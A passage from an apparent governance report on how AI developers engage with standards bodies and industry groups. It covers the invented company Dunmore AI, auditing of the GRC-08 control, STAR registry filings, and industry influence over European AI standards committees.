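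Dunmore publishes one card for each version of a model. This roughly follows another of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls, which advises versioning such disclosures along with the model. But when Dunmore's staff correct a card, they overwrite the old page, so customers cannot tell whether the card mentioned a particular weakness when they signed the contract.

Apart from NIST's publication of the draft, the events in this table are invented.

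| Date in 2026 | What happens | Who acts or decides |
|---|---|---|
| July | NIST publishes the draft | NIST |
| 3 August | A two-page note suggests acting on the card identifier and considering the fields on training data | Senior evaluation engineer |
| 6 August | A check of Dunmore's ten published cards finds that three have changed since release, with no record of how | Documentation lead |
| 18 August | Dunmore accepts the identifier and defers the training data fields | Head of model release, advised by the governance manager and a lawyer |
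| 11 September | Dunmore sends NIST a comment | Engineer, after the lawyer approves the text |
| 28 September | A new template and policy require a version number, a change log and an archive of old cards | Documentation lead drafts; governance manager approves |
| 13 October | A new model comes out with card 1.0 | Head of model release |
| 2 November | Dunmore corrects a test score, publishes card 1.1 and keeps 1.0 online | Documentation lead |

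The head of model release could accept the identifier quickly because it took little work and would help customers even if SC 42 never took up the draft. Training data was harder. The draft recommends adding an entry for each dataset used in training and, where a developer cannot disclose a dataset, describing the characteristics readers are likely to need. Dunmore's lawyer expected this to take months. A developer can leave recommended fields empty and still claim conformity, so waiting was defensible.

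A deferred item needs a review date, or everyone will forget it. Dunmore chose the day INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the project. After that, the wait for a finished standard could be long. National bodies began voting in April 2024 on the draft of another SC 42 document, a taxonomy of what to disclose about AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024, cover). The finished standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), came out 19 months later.

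Dunmore's comment concerned an inconsistency in the July draft. The default template requires a version identifier for datasets that outsiders can access, but only recommends one for models that outsiders can access. Dunmore asked NIST to require one for both. Dunmore had until 16 September to comment, and the lawyer checked the text because NIST makes submissions public.

Anyone could download the draft, so Dunmore could do all of this without a committee seat. The work did require an engineer whose job included reading the draft and a documentation lead who would listen to her. The draft recommends a similar arrangement, in which a "documentarian" coordinates the work and specialists describe their own parts of the model. A seat will matter more once the text moves into INCITS/AI and SC 42.

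### How the process fails

If Dunmore had sent someone from its public policy team who never met the engineers, the card would probably not have changed. That person would have reported, correctly, that the NIST draft was voluntary and might change, but would have had no reason to know that colleagues were overwriting old cards. This is an inference rather than a documented case, but there is public evidence of a company helping to lead a standards group without applying the standard to one of its own products.

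Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, whose specification lets a developer attach a record of origin to an image or video. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a 2026 audit, tested more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA's metadata to files from its meta.ai service, and its platform Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 AI-generated images that Indicator posted there. An October 2025 audit by Indicator had found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. By the second audit Google was applying the metadata more consistently, so improvement was possible within months. The audits do not explain why Meta did not seem to be adding the metadata. Its delegates to C2PA may have pressed for it and lost to a product team with other priorities.

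Sending only engineers can fail too. Updegrove has more than once seen companies invest heavily in a consortium to create a certification brand, which their own marketing departments then ignored when the certified products came out. Sending two delegates from different departments would reduce the risk, though a small company can rarely spare them.

Confidentiality terms can also prevent a delegate from sharing knowledge with colleagues. The copyright notice in ISO/IEC's transparency taxonomy generally forbids posting any part of the standard on an intranet without written permission. This is mostly a nuisance, because a company can buy more copies for 181 Swiss francs each and an employee can usually explain a clause in her own words.

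Terms that restrict the information itself are a bigger problem. Suppose the industry group in Dunmore's second row sends a warning about a flaw in models that process images, and none of the eight named recipients works on those models. The head of adversarial testing then knows about a weakness that she isn't allowed to describe to the person who could fix it. No public account describes such a case at an AI company, but if one happened, the same terms would probably prevent the company from disclosing it. Before it joins, Dunmore could avoid the problem by negotiating access for job roles instead of named people. It could also ask the sender for a version of the test that more staff may see.

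Other memberships outlast their purpose. Updegrove writes that when a representative leaves, companies frequently "forget" that they belong to a consortium and sometimes waste thousands of dollars in prepaid fees. A central register of memberships prevents this if someone checks it. A membership that is active but no longer useful is harder to notice, because the delegate may enjoy the meetings and the group's name looks good on a transparency page.

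A renewal review should compare what the company wanted from the group with what it got. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, made this comparison publicly in October 2020 when it resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI), a forum for companies and civil society. It had joined a year earlier hoping to influence how companies behaved, but wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Other members might have judged the companies more kindly, because Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, which the Partnership was never likely to endorse.

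Dunmore's review is due in December. The administrator proposes to assign OWASP, for a six-month trial, to a developer who builds applications on the company's models. If the last column is still "none" in June and the developer cannot name anything useful she has learned, Dunmore will remove the row.

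## How engagement is evidenced and audited

Dunmore's register records what the company believes it gained from each group. An auditor tests that belief against audit evidence, meaning the records, interviews and observations she uses to judge whether a control works. For GRC-08, most of this evidence shows that employees participated. Evidence that the company then changed what it did is rarer and harder to collect.

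### The four stages for GRC-08

In its June 2026 guidelines for model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance divides the audit of GRC-08 into four stages. The checks in the table and the examples of evidence in the last row come from those guidelines. The other evidence and all the weak answers are illustrations.

| Stage | What the auditor checks | Audit evidence | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
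| Policy examination | Whether a documented strategy encourages engagement and gives a reason for it | A strategy that links each type of group to a risk or a legal duty | A policy that repeats the wording of the control |
| Policy assessment | Whether the groups are relevant and suitable staff are responsible for them | A register with owners; job descriptions | A page of logos, or one manager listed as owner of every group |
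| Program evaluation | Whether the company has a way to select, approve or evaluate groups, and whether it uses what it learns | Approval forms, renewal reviews, meeting notes, records of decisions | A quarterly slide headed "industry update" |
| Implementation validation | Whether staff really take part, and whether a sample of groups fits the company's objectives | Conference presentations, working group records, research collaborations, advisory board documents | A membership certificate |

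A company can pass the policy examination by writing a document, so the auditor has to look at what the document commits it to. Two Texas universities have published policies under PM-15, the similar NIST control, that show how little a policy can commit to. Tarleton State University's *PM-15* makes the chief information security officer responsible, then repeats the control's three purposes almost word for word without naming any groups. The policy at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi does much the same. Tarleton's policy also refers to internal procedures, which may contain more. But if an AI company handed over only a policy like this, the auditor would have nothing to test later. A better policy gives a reason for joining a group that is specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a company might join because its models can find software flaws and it needs to hear how attackers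 use such models. The auditor can then check whether the group has provided any of that information.

For the policy assessment, the guidelines list data scientists, model risk leads and infrastructure architects as examples of suitable owners. Lawyers and public policy staff are not among the examples, but the guidelines don't rule them out. The quickest way to test whether an owner is involved is to interview her. If she can't describe what the group discussed at its last meeting, or name a colleague she told about it, she probably owns the membership in name only.

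Program evaluation is the only stage that deals with the use of outside knowledge, and a company can pass it with an internal briefing. Implementation validation then returns to measuring participation, because all the evidence listed for it shows employees' activity outside the company rather than any effect inside it.

In the same guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance sets a more demanding test for GRC-07, the control on mapping laws and standards. The auditor samples obligations and looks for evidence that the company considered them or reflected them in its documents. In an equivalent test for GRC-08, the auditor would sample the warnings and draft clauses the company received, as well as the groups they came from.

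The audit steps for secure software development include another check that GRC-08 lacks. The auditor obtains an inventory of models and compares it with training logs and other records to confirm that it is complete. Without this check, a company could leave neglected memberships off its list before the auditor chose her sample. She could catch this by asking the finance department for a record of every payment to an association and by checking the groups' public member lists. Under the guidelines, auditors should use professional judgement and adapt the procedures, so she is free to do both.

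### How PM-15 and control 5.6 compare

NIST publishes its assessment procedures separately from its controls, in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*. The procedure for PM-15 requires an assessor to determine whether the organisation has established and institutionalised contact for each of the control's three purposes. The assessor can examine documents such as the risk management strategy and membership lists, interview people, and test the processes and any automated tools that support the contact.

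The list of possible interviewees includes people from the outside groups. GRC-08's guidelines have no equivalent, which is unfortunate because a committee chair could quickly tell an assessor whether a company's delegate reads the drafts or has stopped attending meetings. Even with the list, assessors choose whom to interview, so they may not speak to the chair.

This procedure comes from the guide's fourth revision, which NIST replaced with *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022). When NIST released the draft of the new revision, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it stressed that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits".

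Certification audits for ISO/IEC 27001 usually treat control 5.6 more lightly. According to *ISO 27001 control 5.6 Contact with special interest groups*, guidance from the compliance company Advisera, the auditor might check whether the company has identified relevant groups and whether it communicates with them when required. If either is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity, a formal finding that the company does not meet a requirement. Advisera recommends a written procedure but does not consider it mandatory.

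In *ISO 27001 Annex A 5.6 Contact With Special Interest Groups*, Barker, a lead auditor who wrote High Table's compliance toolkit, tells companies that the auditor will check that they belong to a group but is "unlikely" to "dig too deeply". An employee may have to explain their involvement and what they get from it. He suggests that companies struggling to think of a group sign up to High Table's own newsletter to "tick the box".

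His advice for auditing the control in depth is much more demanding. Its ten steps include collecting proof that memberships are not "ghost" memberships, updating the risk register when a group identifies a new threat, and reviewing every year whether each group provided anything the company could act on. An audit of the same control can therefore be a ten-minute check or a serious investigation. The ten-minute check is understandable, because a certification auditor has dozens of other controls to cover in a few days, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate which kind of audit the company went through. Guidance for a deeper check exists in an ISO technical report, listed on the EU portal Interoperable Europe, on how auditors can verify how far an organisation has implemented its security controls.

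### What each kind of evidence is worth

The evidence for engagement, from weakest to strongest, is a membership invoice, an attendance record, a contribution to a draft, and a change the auditor can trace to something learned outside the company.

Barker includes fee records among the evidence a company should keep. They are useful for showing that the company has paid and its membership is current, but they don't show that it participates. The companies Updegrove described would also have had invoices, even though they forgot they belonged to a consortium after their delegate left.

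Attendance is better evidence than an invoice because it takes an employee's time, but it shows only that she was in the room or on the call. She may have spent the meeting answering email, or listened carefully and told nobody. Invoices and attendance records both measure what a company puts in, and they would look the same at a company that ignored everything it heard. In the chemical industry, members of a voluntary safety scheme did not outperform non-members, which is another reason not to take joining as a sign of good conduct.

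A contribution, such as a written comment or a warning to other members, shows that someone understood the subject well enough to add to it. The group keeps its own copy, so the auditor does not have to rely on the company's. But contributions pass knowledge to people outside the company and don't show whether the company applies it. An engineer can write excellent comments on how to document a model while her employer's own documentation stays poor.

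To trace a change, the auditor starts with a dated item from outside the company and follows it to an internal note, a decision by someone with authority, and a new version of a model, test or policy. The dates must be in the right order, and the new version must differ from the old one in a way that matches the item. Version histories for code and tests are particularly useful because they are harder to backdate than a memo.

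Even when an auditor can trace a change to an outside group, the company might have made it anyway. The auditor can search for a ticket or plan that proposed the same change before the group's input arrived. If there is one, the group may have sped the change up or merely supplied a respectable reason for it. A traced change may also do nothing for safety, for example if it adds a bad test.

A well-documented refusal to adopt a draft clause can be as good evidence of engagement as a change in practice. Dunmore deferred the training data fields in NIST's draft and recorded why, which shows that the draft had reached people who could act on it. An auditor who gave credit only for changes would encourage companies to adopt every draft clause they saw, including those the committee later deletes.

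### An audit of Dunmore AI

In the invented example, an outside auditor visits Dunmore in mid-December 2026 and reviews the year to 30 November. She first compares the register with the finance department's records. All seven paid memberships are on the register, and the other five memberships listed there are free. She then samples four of the 12 groups.

| Group | Best evidence | Weakness | Her conclusion |
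|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS/AI and related NIST drafts | A new model card policy, traced to NIST's July draft | Dunmore will revisit the training data fields only when INCITS/AI acts, which could take years | Works well |
| Industry group for risk warnings | Two tests added on 19 November, a week after a warning arrived | She may not read the warning | Probably works |
| NIST working group on AI risk | Attendance at nine of ten meetings and one internal briefing | No decision on anything the delegate heard | Passes, with little sign of use |
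| OWASP | One answer on a mailing list in February | No owner since May and no resulting change since July 2025 | Finding: nobody is responsible |

The industry group is the hardest to check, because only eight named employees may see its warnings and the auditor is not one of them. Dunmore shows the auditor the ticket with the technical details removed. She confirms that the tests did not exist before 12 November and watches an engineer run them. She also borrows a method from NIST's procedure by asking the group's staff to confirm the date they sent the warning. She still can't judge whether the tests address the flaw in the warning, but these checks are far better than relying on the register alone.

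The guidelines are easy to satisfy. Dunmore's delegate to the working group did so by attending regularly and briefing her colleagues once. The auditor can only suggest that Dunmore record what it decided about the points in that briefing.

The only formal finding concerns OWASP, which had no assigned owner at Dunmore. Dunmore had already spotted the vacancy and proposed a new owner, but took seven months to do so. A separate control on remediation requires the company to have a corrective action plan and report on its progress. The next auditor should check whether the new owner has done anything. One vacancy among 12 groups would probably not cause Dunmore to fail GRC-08 as a whole.

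The auditor chose the four groups deliberately, taking two that claimed results and two that looked weak, so her findings say little about the other eight. A random sample would be fairer but could easily miss a problem. Suppose three of the 12 memberships were dormant. The chance that a random sample of four would include none of them is

C(9,4) / C(12,4) = 126 / 495 ≈ 25%

where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four groups from *n*. If only one membership were dormant, the sample would miss it two times in three. With such a short list, it makes more sense to check the owner and latest contribution of all 12 groups and save the sampling for the slower work of tracing changes.

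### Counting changes and days of warning

Dunmore also keeps two measures of its own that the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for GRC-08 don't require, though the guidelines cover metrics in other areas, such as application security.

The first measure is the share of outside items that led to a change. In the year under review, Dunmore logged 40 items, and 12 led to a recorded change, a rate of 30%. This shows that the company records outside items and sometimes acts on them, but not whether 30% is good. A company with excellent tests may have a low rate because it has already dealt with most of the problems it is warned about. The rate also counts a corrected typo in a policy the same as a test that stops a dangerous release. Small movements in the rate mean little, since a fall from 12 changes to eight next year could easily be chance.

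A company can also easily raise the rate without doing anything useful. If Dunmore logged an item only once a change looked likely, it might record 15 items and the same 12 changes, for a rate of 80%. It could also credit an outside group with changes that its engineers had already planned.

The auditor learns more from the 28 items that did not lead to a change. Dunmore rejected 15 with reasons, deferred eight until a stated date or event, and has no decision on the other five. The process failed on those five, which the 30% figure does not show.

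The second measure is how early warnings arrive. Five risk alerts reached Dunmore 3, 10, 14, 21 and 60 days before the risk became public, a median of 14 days. The median is a better summary than the mean of 21.6 days because the 60-day alert accounts for much of the mean.

Two weeks of warning is useful only if the company can act in that time. If Dunmore needs 15 days to test and repair a model, only the alerts that arrived 21 and 60 days before publication gave it enough time. The auditor should therefore compare each alert's date with the dates of both the repair and publication.

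The median leaves out every risk that Dunmore first heard about from the news. If there were five of these, each with a lead of zero days, the median for all ten risks would be 1.5 days. It also excludes alerts about risks that have not become public, because nobody can calculate their lead yet. A company that wanted a better figure could quietly drop the three-day alert, which would raise the median to 17.5 days.

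Giving members a long lead does not always benefit anyone else. Dunmore received the alert 60 days early, and companies outside the group may not have known about the risk during that time. If groups competed on how much warning they gave members, they would have a reason to delay telling the public.

### Levels of assurance

A company's internal auditors can usually see the most. They can read confidential warnings if the group's terms allow it, search the ticket system and return a month later to see what has happened. However, they work for the company they are auditing, and their reports are rarely public.

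The first public level is self-assessment. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the AI Controls Matrix into questions, with space for justifications and evidence. Companies have been able to publish the completed questionnaire in the STAR registry and receive a Level 1 listing since October 2025, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched its STAR for AI programme. No outside auditor checks the answers, and a company could truthfully answer yes on GRC-08 with very little contact.

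A company can earn an extra badge by submitting its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says the service uses AI to score a self-assessment for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity". Since the service analyses what the company has written about itself, a good score is mainly evidence that its answers are well written.

Level 2 adds a third-party check, but its extent depends on the route. At its launch in November 2025, Level 2 required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a passing score from Valid-AI-ted. ISO/IEC 42001 has no control on contact with outside groups, so a company could have reached Level 2 without any person outside the company asking about GRC-08.

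Companies now have more routes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes how they can extend an ISO/IEC 27001 certification, an ISO/IEC 42001 certification or a SOC 2 engagement, in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls. It says the ISO/IEC 42001 route demonstrates that the additional AI controls are "implemented and assessed", which suggests a closer check than at launch. A company that takes the ISO/IEC 27001 route will often have already been asked some questions about control 5.6, though only for security groups. A customer who cares about GRC-08 should ask which route the company took and whether a person tested that control.

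### Which frontier companies have filed

Of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, only Microsoft had an AI questionnaire in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry in the second half of 2026, and it was out of date. The *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* shows a questionnaire from 18 November 2025, a Level 2 listing and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The registry marked the questionnaire "deprecated" after Microsoft did not update it within its validity period. The Cloud Security Alliance cautions that this label does not necessarily mean a company has stopped complying.

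The listing covers Microsoft's office software, including its Copilot assistant, so it is better evidence about Microsoft as a seller of applications than as a developer of models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft Azure*, opened in 2016 for the company's cloud platform, showed no AI questionnaire in August 2026.

In May 2026, Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* named Anthropic among the companies that had submitted to the STAR registry. But on 1 December, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, opened in October 2025, showed only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That certificate was probably the submission, and it does not cover GRC-08.

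OpenAI and Google had filed only under the older cloud programme. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu*, opened in 2024, showed a cloud questionnaire from June 2025 that the registry had marked as deprecated by August 2026. The Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* still had no AI questionnaire in November. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Google Cloud Platform*, which dates from 2017, had a more recent cloud questionnaire, from June 2026, and third-party assessments from September 2025, but its *Listings for Google* showed no AI questionnaire for any Google service in August.

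The cloud filings are still relevant because the cloud catalogue also contains GRC-08, as Plerion's *CSA CCM GRC-08* shows. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* explains that the questionnaire records how a service implements each control in that catalogue, so OpenAI and Google should each have given an answer about cloud groups. Those answers would not have to mention any group concerned with dangerous capabilities or model safety.

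*Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, counts the publication of the company's questionnaires as a form of transparency. This is fair, since customers can compare the answers with what the company says elsewhere. But no frontier developer appears to have published an auditor's findings on GRC-08, and reports on certification do not supply them. When Microsoft's Copilot was recertified with no nonconformities, Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* listed governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management among the areas evaluated, but not outside engagement.

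### What outsiders can check

Journalists, researchers and customers can't access a company's ticket system, so they rely on what the company and the groups it works with publish, which varies a great deal.

| Body | What is public | What an outsider can learn about one company |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Drafts with named authors, mailing list archives and meeting records | What its employees proposed, what they objected to and when |
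| NIST consultations | Drafts, comment deadlines, submissions and final texts | What it asked for, if it commented in its own name |
| SC 42 and JTC 21 | Member countries, drafts at public enquiry and finished standards | Usually nothing, unless the company or its delegate discloses it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies and joint publications | That it is a member |

The IETF is open enough that outsiders can tell active participants from silent ones. But people take part as individuals, and an engineer who changes jobs may keep working on the same draft, so linking activity to a company requires matching names with employers at the right dates.

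NIST consultations leave a public record of drafts and final versions. NIST's web page for its current assessment guide lists a draft dated 3 August 2021 and a final version dated 25 January 2022, and links to a list of later changes. In a consultation like this, an outsider could compare the draft, a company's comment and the final text to see whether the text moved towards what the company wanted. This comparison is useful for studying influence, but it does not show whether the company changed its own practice.

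A standard published by SC 42 or JTC 21 doesn't show whether a company wrote part of a clause or attended meetings without contributing. Some of this confidentiality is justified. Delegates negotiate more freely when they can change their minds privately, and warnings about unrepaired flaws should not go on a public mailing list. But a group could publish attendance by company, or a list of the companies that contributed to each document, without revealing what anyone said.

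Independent ratings of AI companies, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, can draw only on public material and what companies choose to disclose. A rating that gave points for memberships would mostly reward companies with enough staff to send representatives. It would be fairer to credit companies for publishing changes they made and naming the standard or warning that prompted each one.

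Outsiders can sometimes test the product instead of relying on company documents. Indicator did this when it checked whether AI-generated images carried C2PA metadata. This method works for standards with visible results, such as labels and model cards, but it is much harder to use for internal safety tests, which may not visibly affect the model's public behaviour.

Companies could make their changes easier to trace. Large developers covered by SB 53 already have to publish their reasons for material changes to their safety frameworks, and they could also name any outside source that prompted a change. Dunmore, which keeps its old model cards online, could do something similar for its documentation. Its change log shows customers that it corrected a test score in November, and it could add a line explaining that the log itself exists because an engineer read a NIST draft.

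## Undue influence, unequal access and competition law

A company's contributions to a draft standard show that it took part, but they may also have weakened the standard. An engineer who rewrites a clause on safety testing may make it clearer, easier for her employer to meet, or both. Committees need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for companies that will have to follow the standard.

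### How a company bends a standard

A standard is easiest to influence before a text exists. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame", after which everyone else has to propose changes to its text. Somebody must write the first draft, and a policy that a company has already tried may be a good one, so this isn't necessarily an abuse. But that company starts out closer to compliance than its competitors may be.

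A company can also make a clause vague. Suppose a committee is writing about attacks hidden in web pages, and one member company's AI agent obeys 5% of them. Under the draft, providers "shall" test for such attacks and "shall not" release an agent that obeys more than 1%. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The company proposes that providers "should carry out testing appropriate to the risk". It could then release its agent without breaching the standard, and the proposal would sound reasonable because the right limit does depend on what an agent can do. Alternatively, the company could accept the 1% limit and propose a test on which its own agent does well.

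Large companies can also send more people. A multinational with branches in several EU countries can join the mirror committee in each, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that some companies pay consultants to speak for them in other countries. At JTC 21 meetings, participants hear only an expert's name and country. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

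Some companies' employees also lead national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations to JTC 21, and Microsoft co-hosted the committee's plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. A head of delegation must present the position her national committee agreed on rather than her employer's. But she can still support that position half-heartedly, or time a clarifying question to raise doubts about it.

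A company with enough money can also outlast its opponents. If a change of wording would save it €2 million and another round of drafting costs it €30,000 in staff time, it gains on average by objecting again even with a one-in-50 chance of success, because the expected saving is €40,000. A charity with €30,000 a year for all its standards work can afford only one such round a year, however much the clause matters to the people it represents.

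### What consensus rules prevent

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. The convenor, who chairs a working group, judges whether its members have reached consensus.

This rule makes it hard for one company to force through a clause that competitors, consumer groups and several countries' experts all oppose. However, it protects only opponents who keep objecting, so those who run out of money or miss a meeting no longer count as sustained opposition. Seven employees of the same company can also look like broad support if they come from seven countries.

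Companies can also use the consensus rule to block a strict clause, and the group may then settle on vague wording that nobody objects to strongly enough to block. Consensus is therefore better at stopping a standard that favours one company than at stopping one that requires little of any company. The national vote comes later and is usually on the whole text, so a country that objects to one weak clause has to decide whether to reject several years' work over it.

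Commercial stakes can also slow a committee down. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) built a simple model of committees that decide by consensus and tested it on the IETF, where working groups look for "rough consensus" without formal votes. He studied the years 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from a mainly academic network to a commercial one. He compared proposals for standards with documents that went through much the same process but would not become standards. Companies had less to gain from the wording of those documents. He used the share of participants from private companies to estimate how much money was at stake.

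Standards took longer as commercial participation grew, but the other documents did not show the same pattern. Simcoe attributes the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit. The comparison makes his explanation more convincing, because a general shortage of volunteers should have delayed both kinds of document. But the study measures delay, and a standard that takes longer may be better or worse as a result. Most internet standards also exist to make products work together, which gives rivals a strong reason to agree eventually. AI companies have less reason to agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities, since their models can operate without one.

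### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

In the best-documented dispute over an AI Act standard, large technology companies did not get what they reportedly wanted. American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's quality-management standard, according to an unnamed expert cited by Corporate Europe Observatory who was active in both JTC 21 and SC 42. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality-management standard. Using ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act would have been convenient for any company that already followed it.

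In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to an organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said that under the ISO definition, a company could have balanced harm to people's rights against its own profit. Nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21 as part of a law.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping the parts that fitted and departing from the rest. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, and JTC 21 then wrote EN 18286.

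JTC 21 had a law to compare the draft with and an official reviewer who could reject it. Many groups lack these advantages, and a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum has neither. Some interviewees suspected that companies that wanted to keep the work at ISO welcomed the delay, so the outcome may not have been a complete defeat for them. Corporate Europe Observatory offers no proof that anyone caused the delay deliberately.

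International standards still influence the European ones. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 had high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven editors represented companies.

### Who sits on the committees

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its experts' employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on the committee or whom others described as members. It found 143 people, including a few from conference profiles and similar pages. The table compares them with the national committees whose members the Observatory could identify.

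| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| AFNOR's AI committee, France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI's AI committee, UK (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Dutch AI committee (52 members) | 58% | Not reported | Not reported |

The JTC 21 figure combines 54 people from corporations with 24 from consultancies. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The investigation does not mention anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that only develops AI models may therefore have to follow standards written by larger rivals with decades of committee experience.

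The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search missed at least 57. If the total were exactly 200, the industry share could range from 39%, if everyone missed worked outside industry, to about 68%, if they all worked in it. Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to expect bias in who lists their membership online, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a committee seat than a civil servant does.

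A questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group sent to members in March 2025 produced a conflicting count. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority (European Commission, 2025).

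The two counts may differ mainly over consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, its industry share would have been 38%, and "more than half" of the sample would have come from elsewhere. Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire's results are behind a login, and the Commission's reply gives no response rate. Probably about half of JTC 21's experts come from industry, but the exact share depends on who the consultants work for.

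It is also hard to tell from a headcount who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there kept track of AI standards and at most five wrote them. If three of those five worked for large companies, recruiting ten more academics who rarely attend would make the membership list look more balanced but would barely change the drafting.

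### The defence of industry's role

The Commission argues that turning law into technical specifications requires industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to involve companies, especially when a committee needs to know whether a test is feasible. It is a weaker reason to let them settle questions that expertise can't answer. For example, a company's engineers may know best how to measure discrimination in hiring software, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk of it job applicants should accept.

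National bodies cast the votes, as supporters of the system also point out, so a company can't win simply by filling a European working group. But each country forms its position in a mirror committee, and the three national committees in the table also had industry majorities. A multinational can argue its case in several mirror committees, while a small company usually has access to only one. Trade unions and consumer groups with official status at European level can join the discussion there but can't vote.

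EU law says the European standards bodies must encourage wider participation, and the Commission's request for the AI Act standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report on it every six months. Neither the law nor the request sets a quota. The EU also pays four organisations to represent interests that markets tend to leave out.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year, all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
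|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

Small Business Standards convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the convenor judges whether the group has reached consensus. This is the strongest evidence that large technology companies do not control JTC 21. But small companies also have commercial interests, and may be as keen as large ones to keep requirements light.

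The four grants total only about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to medical devices. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described consolidating feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. Another participant from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents.

The Commission's review is a better safeguard than the grants. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft standard for the Act. They found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The European Parliament and member states can also object formally after the Commission cites a standard. These checks can catch a standard that falls short of the law, but they are less useful where the law is vague, because a lenient reading may still be permissible.

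### Disclosure and funding

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make the committees' minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission rejected the comparison because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and a similar rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That objection is sound against a ban on experts with conflicts of interest, but a rule that made experts name their employer or client would exclude nobody. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.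 That argument is more plausible for drafts than for a list of employers.

The European Ombudsman told the Commission in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that important issues remained, including the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. She nevertheless gave the Commission non-binding advice to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

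Some of the standards work is already more open than usual. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the inclusiveness group reviews, helps outsiders follow the committees. It reached its eleventh edition in November 2025.

The cheapest improvement would be to name participants' employers, so that convenors could treat colleagues from one company as one voice when judging consensus. Funding would do the most good if it paid for drafting time, since so few people write the text. Two civil society experts with travel costs covered and half their week to spend on a standard would probably change it more than 20 who can only comment at public enquiry.

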